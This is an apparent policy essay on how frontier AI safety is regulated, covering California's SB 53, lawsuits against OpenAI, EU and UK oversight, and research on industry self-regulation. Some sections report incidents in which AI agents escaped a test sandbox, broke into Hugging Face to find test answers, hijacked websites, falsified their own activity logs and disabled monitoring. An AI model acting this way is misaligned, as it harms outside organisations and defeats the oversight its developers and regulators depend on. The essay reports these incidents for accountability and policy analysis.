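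In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not release it until August.

SB 53 would now settle some of these arguments. It requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and its compute threshold means that a company can't exempt a model by describing it as less advanced. Google could still cite an exception for models shared with outsiders mainly for help with development or evaluation, but that would be difficult to argue for a product with paying subscribers.

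### What OpenAI disclosed about its agents

Company reports about the incidents of 2026 are a harder test, because the companies were describing their own failures. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models found a flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the internet, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

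OpenAI then let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their reports in August gave the public far more detail than any law required. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how badly its security had failed, or how well it had responded. The reports are therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI followed its own policies.

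Other incidents took longer to emerge. OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to the state lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. On 23 September, about three months later, news organisations reported a breach of an Australian government healthcare database. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public learned of it only through a Reuters report in September. The hijacking also fell outside the period that METR and Redwood had agreed to study.

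OpenAI disclosed its role fastest in the case where the victim had already gone public. It may have been slow to admit the other breaches, or it may have discovered them only when it searched its records after July. Late discovery would make the company look less secretive but also less able to monitor its agents. OpenAI said in October that it had continued a broader review of its models' activity and notified affected organisations, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing when it found each incident.

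The total number of incidents is also in dispute. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, writes in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that there were 80 attacks on other organisations. IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI reported the 80 cases and that nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks. Some may have involved an agent that never left the company's systems.

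Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office and published detailed technical reports. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can publish a lot about one incident and still withhold a complete list of incidents.

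Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, and Meta later publicised its own incidents. KQED pointed out in July that silence from other developers did not show that their models had behaved better. Voluntary disclosure gives developers a reason not to search their records carefully and publish what they find, because those that do look worse than those that don't, at least until a law makes everyone report the same things.

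### The first alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

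OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in this model, based on its tests and the judgement of its staff, including the Safety Advisory Group. But it admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and was using substitutes until it developed better ones.

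OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This objection is strong even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because a company that can interpret its framework in a document published with the model can decide what it promised when keeping the promise would be most inconvenient.

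A court would not have to accept the company's interpretation, but only the attorney general can bring a case against a company for violating its framework. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation remains unproven, but it exposed a problem with the law. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework.

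A similar case could be harder to bring now, because the state would first have to show that OpenAI made the promise in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and not only in its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

### What California receives

Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential channel, described on the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers must send the summaries every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

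On the three-month schedule, California could have received two summaries from OpenAI before the July attack. Of all the filings, these are where officials would have been most likely to learn about dangerous unreleased models. But a company summarises only the assessments it has made, so if OpenAI had not recognised that its agents could escape, officials would not have learned it from the summaries.

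CalMatters (2025) noted before SB 53 took effect that the law would not give the public full visibility. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the law calls for its information to be anonymous and combined. The report could show how many incidents the office reviewed, but would not name the companies that reported them.

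Confidentiality can protect trade secrets and keep security flaws from attackers, but it makes compliance difficult to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was complaining that even the legislators overseeing the law could not tell, not accusing any particular company.

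### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require harm. One covers death or bodily injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, another covers death or bodily injury from a loss of control, and the third covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and, as far as anyone has shown, caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

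The fourth category comes closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. It is not entirely clear whether this exclusion covers OpenAI's test. KQED concluded that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and METR found that the agents had also falsified parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that a hacking test is not designed to make a model fake its records. The state would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

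Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting. The bill's definition of reportable incidents included models acting autonomously without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been hurt. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, because its audits would have begun only in 2026 and might not have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

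OpenAI's August proposal for amending SB 53 would cover some such incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed monitoring for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. An agent that hijacked a public website without reaching any confidential information might not count under that definition. Officials would also learn nothing new from the monitoring unless the law required the company to report what it found.

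On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make companies report more loss-of-control incidents, have independent bodies verify their frameworks, and admit outside safety evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked how the state could require a way to shut models down in an emergency, as SB 1047 would have. The agencies had until 16 November to reply, and Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

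*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 researchers, defends the law's basic approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. So far, California has trusted companies much more than it has checked their claims. The researchers say the state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and more information about serious incidents.

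The state will find it hard to build that expertise because it must compete with much richer companies for people who understand the law. One of the 13 researchers, Michael Chen, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, so their new jobs are weak grounds for dismissing the report.

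### European powers since August 2026

The European Commission has stronger powers than California, but by early December it had been able to use them for only four months. It had promised that during the first year of developers' duties, which ended on 2 August 2026, it would assume good faith if signatories of the Code of Practice had not yet carried out all their commitments. The Hugging Face attack happened about three weeks before that year ended.

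The code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is killed or injured. As a signatory, OpenAI may therefore have owed European officials a report that it did not owe California, depending on whether the attack met the code's definition of a serious incident. Developers do not have to publish these reports, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a company sent one.

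The AI Office can now compare a company's records with its reports, so a company that withheld an incident would take a bigger legal risk than a year earlier. But before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Even a vigorous investigation could easily take longer than four months, so the absence of a fine would be weak evidence of how well companies are complying or how strict the AI Office will be.

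### Consumer-protection law and false safety claims

California's first major lawsuit over OpenAI's safety practices relies on much older law. Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance (roughly, a danger to the community). Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

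The title page of Bonta's complaint does not mention SB 53. That law could still play a role, because California's Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes. But the two claims named there do not require an incident to reach SB 53's thresholds, so the state can argue that OpenAI misled the public even though the company did not have to report to the emergency office.

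The deception claim shows how a company's later disclosures can be used as evidence that its earlier assurances were false. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it was ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he supports this by pointing to OpenAI's report in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

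OpenAI has acknowledged the attack but has not accepted Bonta's explanation of it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it does not address the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own safeguards. When IBTimes UK reported on the filing, no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

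Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from any misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but courts can count thousands of violations when a company repeats a misleading claim. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

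Private groups are also suing under the same law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, four nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that run xAI's business of unfair competition. One of their examples is a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. They cite an ABC News headline that attributes the incident to an Anthropic model. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. A nonprofit can sometimes do this by showing that it had to divert resources to deal with the problem, but many of the incidents harmed someone other than the plaintiffs.

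The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, has also opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. An inquiry lets the agency collect evidence and is not a finding that any company lied. If the FTC brings a deception case, it will have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That would be easier to show for a business that bought a model for its security than for someone who used a free chatbot and never read the system card.

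Consumer-protection law partly closes the gap that SB 53 leaves around voluntary policies, because it bars a developer from using them to lie to customers about what it does. The law works best against specific statements about present practice, such as "we monitor every test," which can be proved false. A claim like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to prove or disprove. A promise about the future, such as a pledge to pause, is harder to challenge if the company meant it at the time and later withdrew it openly, as Anthropic did. Lawsuits over false claims could make developers more accurate, but they could also lead companies, on their lawyers' advice, to publish fewer specific promises.

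## Whether self-regulation weakens the demand for law

Companies also have a political reason to make safety promises. If an industry seems to be dealing with a problem itself, voters and officials may push less for a law. Critics suspect this has happened with AI. Testing that suspicion would require comparing how much people want a law after companies act with how much they would have wanted one if companies had not acted. Researchers have made that comparison in environmental policy, where voluntary programmes have a much longer history.

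### How a voluntary step can prevent a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model in which companies first choose how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. The public sees the reductions and decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for regulation. If people do campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Companies therefore have a reason to reduce pollution just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the time and money.

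Suppose a law on AI testing would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 30, leaving a net gain of 70. Developers then voluntarily adopt practices worth 75. A law would now add only 25, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 75 instead of 70, and the developers avoid a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues found that under certain conditions, such voluntary action leaves both sides better off, after accounting for what they would have spent on influencing policy.

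But the public has to know what it is getting. If the developers promise practices worth 75 and deliver only 40, a law would still add 60 at a cost of 30, and people who knew this would campaign for it. People who can't tell that the developers fell short won't campaign. They will be left with 40, which is 30 less than they would have had under the law, after subtracting its cost. This is a realistic danger with AI, since Wang and colleagues could confirm only about half of what companies had promised the White House.

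Developers can also offer less if campaigning becomes more expensive. If hostile advertising raised the cost of a campaign from 30 to 60, a voluntary step worth just over 40 would be enough to prevent the campaign. Election spending and voluntary commitments can therefore work together, even if different people in the industry handle each.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that a campaign was becoming more likely, and found that companies cut their releases as membership grew. This suggests that companies act voluntarily when they fear regulation, although conservationists may also have put pressure on local plants directly. The study does not show that the cuts prevented any laws.

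### Experiments on voluntary programmes

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action reduces the demand for regulation. They ran experiments on three groups that often ask for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached through Audubon, a bird-conservation organisation.

The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. Depending on the version, companies would use containers with 70% or 30% recycled content, and either all or half of the companies in the industry would take part.

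Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less interested in strict regulation, especially when the whole industry joined. In a simulation that Malhotra (2019) summarises for Stanford's business school, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry adopted a weak programme, and 4% when it adopted a strong one. The weak programme therefore gave the industry about four-fifths of the political benefit of the strong one (52 of 64 percentage points).

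These are percentages of simulated contests, not of people who changed their minds. If the two sides are closely matched, a small change in opinion can reverse most of the results. The researchers asked the same people twice within one survey, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed the new information was supposed to matter. In a real debate, opponents of the programme would have time to reply.

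Some of this should carry over to AI. Participation mattered most in the experiments, and the frontier industry has so few companies that a government can get most of them to sign the same document, as the White House did in 2023. Officials were also among those who lost interest in strict rules, and they are much more likely than voters to have heard of a safety framework.

The effect on voters is harder to apply to AI. People in the experiments were told exactly what companies would do and how many would do it. Few voters know what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, so it can't reassure many of them directly. A promise of "adequate" safeguards is also much vaguer than a promise to use 30% recycled content in packaging. If people judge a programme mainly by how many companies join, they may not notice that vagueness. Malhotra suggests that outside bodies may need to audit companies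 and tell the public what they find.

Voluntary action can also strengthen the demand for law. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and found that a company's announcement of a practice could increase public support for a law requiring it, although the effect depended on people's politics. One possible reason is that the announcement makes people see the issue as one the government should regulate.

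The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had started doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about much stricter ones. A published safety framework could therefore make people more willing to require frameworks and less willing to require licences. This pattern fits the choices of the governors of California and New York better than the choices of the legislators, who had voted to ban dangerous releases.

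### Public opinion on AI regulation

Nobody appears to have run the same kind of experiment on AI, telling some people about companies' safety commitments and measuring whether they then want less regulation. The closest is a survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary policies and asked which they preferred. The policies varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

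Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose policies that put safety first than those that put innovation first. They favored government control over company control by only about three points. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government control, those in Brazil slightly preferred company control, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

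The small gap suggests that people care more about the purpose of the rules than about who runs them. If so, many might accept self-regulation by companies that convincingly put safety first. But the survey asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about how developers train frontier models. People did prefer government to companies for policing and war, but had no clear preference for workplaces. The policies were also imaginary, so respondents did not have to decide whether they believed a particular company's promises.

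Those promises could weaken the demand for law by increasing trust in AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analyses an American survey, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. But people may trust the companies because they already dislike regulation, rather than because any commitment persuaded them. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and general support for regulating AI. They also found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more, which counts against the idea that learning about the industry generally reassures people.

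Many Americans may not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In Verasight's 2026 poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and a third did not know enough to judge. Voluntary commitments will probably do little to satisfy people this suspicious, though they might still reassure the officials who represent them.

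The same poll found that 89% of adults supported mandatory disclosure of safety tests, but answering a pollster takes little effort. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, the public gets a law only if people think it is worth campaigning for. Voluntary action could leave the 89% unchanged and still make fewer supporters willing to call a legislator, give money or change their vote.

### The record of other industries

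The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how a voluntary scheme can look better than it is. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the industry's main trade association started it in 1989 in response to negative public opinion. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside certification and no penalties for poor performance.

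In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members clean up faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. By some later estimates, joining raised a plant's air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and output, by 7–9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

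Lenox identifies three problems that could explain such results. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from joining a respected programme (adverse selection). Once it has joined, it can do less than it promised if outsiders can't tell (moral hazard). Other companies can benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work (free riding). All three problems could arise among AI developers, since the public often can't tell a careful framework from a vague one.

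In partial answer, the industry told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. So members were still improving, but membership does not seem to have been the reason.

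The record is mixed on whether Responsible Care weakened the demand for law. Congress ordered limits on toxic air pollutants in 1990, only a year after the programme began. The industry's security code may have been more useful to it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senators feared that terrorists would target chemical plants, and in July 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill for mandatory federal standards, but the full Senate never voted on it. When Congress acted in 2006, it barred officials from rejecting a plant's plan because it lacked a particular security measure, and let them accept private security programmes as an alternative. The security code probably made that arrangement easier to defend, but companies had also lobbied directly against the stricter bill.

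Voluntary action can also fail to prevent regulation because the harm continues. Malhotra gives the example of Juul, an e-cigarette company that restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours to avoid stronger regulation, but teenage vaping kept rising. Within nine months of his article, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21, and the Food and Drug Administration had announced it would act against most flavoured cartridges. AI companies would be in a similar position if serious incidents continued after they promised to prevent them.

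Self-regulation seems to work better when a regulator is already watching. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep that promise if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely if they had a history of violations.

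This finding weakens companies' case for self-regulation as a substitute for law, because the plants that kept their promises were already subject to a law and checked by officials. It also raises doubt about promises that companies make under pressure. Threatening to punish one plant is different from threatening a whole industry with a new law, but in both cases a company may care more about removing the threat than about changing what it does.

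### Congress, the states and the European Union

Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December 2026, more than three years after the White House commitments. The commitments may have contributed to this, particularly at first, because they gave the government something to announce in July 2023, when senators were holding hearings and had not agreed on a bill. In May 2024, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy that left most of the detailed work to committees.

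However, the Biden administration did not treat companies' voluntary commitments as sufficient. In October 2023, three months after announcing them, Biden used emergency powers to order developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The change of president explains the revocation better than any change in companies' promises.

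Congress also often fails to regulate technology when no voluntary programme can plausibly be the reason. It has debated a general privacy law for more than two decades without passing one. On AI, members disagreed about preemption, Trump preferred voluntary measures, and companies lobbied on the bills directly. By September 2026, the midterm elections had become another obstacle. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said it "would be impossible" to pass an AI bill before the midterms, and probably until the new Congress met. He was trying to pass a narrower bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control, and planned to use a procedure that a single senator can block.

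Congress members' interest in AI safety grew as companies published more safety disclosures, although models also became more dangerous over the same period. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that would require audits, let the government shut down dangerous systems, and pause advanced development until a new agency existed. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Introducing a bill or joining a caucus is easy, so neither shows that a majority would vote for strict rules. But both are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies' safety frameworks made Congress lose interest.

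California and New York did legislate, which could mean that voluntary frameworks increased the demand for law. Legislators in both states had an existing practice to copy, as in the studies by Dana and Nadler. But Democrats held the governorship and legislature in both states, so they could pass a bill without Republican votes, and legislators were partly responding to Congress's failure to act. If the frameworks had been the main cause, they should have encouraged Congress too, since its members could read the same documents.

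The European Union is a weak test because work on the AI Act began before companies published safety frameworks. The EU had also recently passed demanding laws on privacy and online platforms, so it was likely to regulate AI whatever companies promised. It used voluntary pledges to prepare for the law. In September 2024, more than 100 companies signed the AI Pact, promising to start applying parts of the Act early. The Act was already in force by then, so the pledge could not have prevented it.

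### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain has come closest to relying on voluntary testing instead of a law. In November 2023, the government set up an AI Safety Institute, and leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models before release. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has no legal power to demand access or stop a release.

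This arrangement could easily reduce ministers' interest in legislation. The government gets technical information that it would otherwise need a law to obtain, and its experts work closely with the companies. A minister might also worry that a strict bill would make developers less cooperative. In the earlier example, testing provides part of the 100 that a law would be worth, so the rest may not seem worth a political fight.

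The timing suggests a different main cause. Voluntary testing had already begun when the Labour Party, before winning the 2024 election, promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would make the voluntary agreements legally binding within the next year. Ministers therefore treated voluntary testing as the basis for a law, much as Scott Wiener treated company frameworks in California.

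Trump's return to office then made a bill diplomatically awkward. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with his administration. The government also wanted AI investment for economic growth, and a dispute over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work made any AI bill harder to pass. By June, ministers were planning a broader bill that would cover copyright as well as safety, but they had not introduced a frontier bill by December 2026.

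A lack of general public support does not explain the delay. In the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, Britain was among the three countries with the strongest support for regulating AI. Voluntary testing probably made the delay easier to defend rather than causing it, because ministers could point to an institute that was already examining dangerous models.

### The 2026 midterms

American voters still cared about AI at the midterms, despite years of company commitments. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

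The ballot measures are better evidence of what people were willing to do, but they concerned data centres rather than AI models. Residents can notice a data centre's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without reading a system card. Early in 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised that electricity customers would not have to pay for the extra power the companies' data centres needed, but voters still restricted data centres. They may not have heard of the promises or believed them, or they may have objected to something else, such as the loss of farmland.

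The exit poll grouped AI with data centres, so it is weak evidence of what voters think about frontier safety. A voter who calls AI a major factor could want less regulation. The poll also can't show how voters would have felt if companies had published no safety frameworks. Public concern may have grown despite the frameworks, or partly because companies used their own reports to warn people about what their models could do.

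Data centres and AI safety may still merge into one political issue. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, centred his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. Supporters of a safety law could work with the groups that organised against data centres instead of organising from scratch. If that reduced the cost of the campaign in the earlier example from 30 to 10, a voluntary step worth 75 would no longer prevent the campaign, and the developers would have to offer more than 90.
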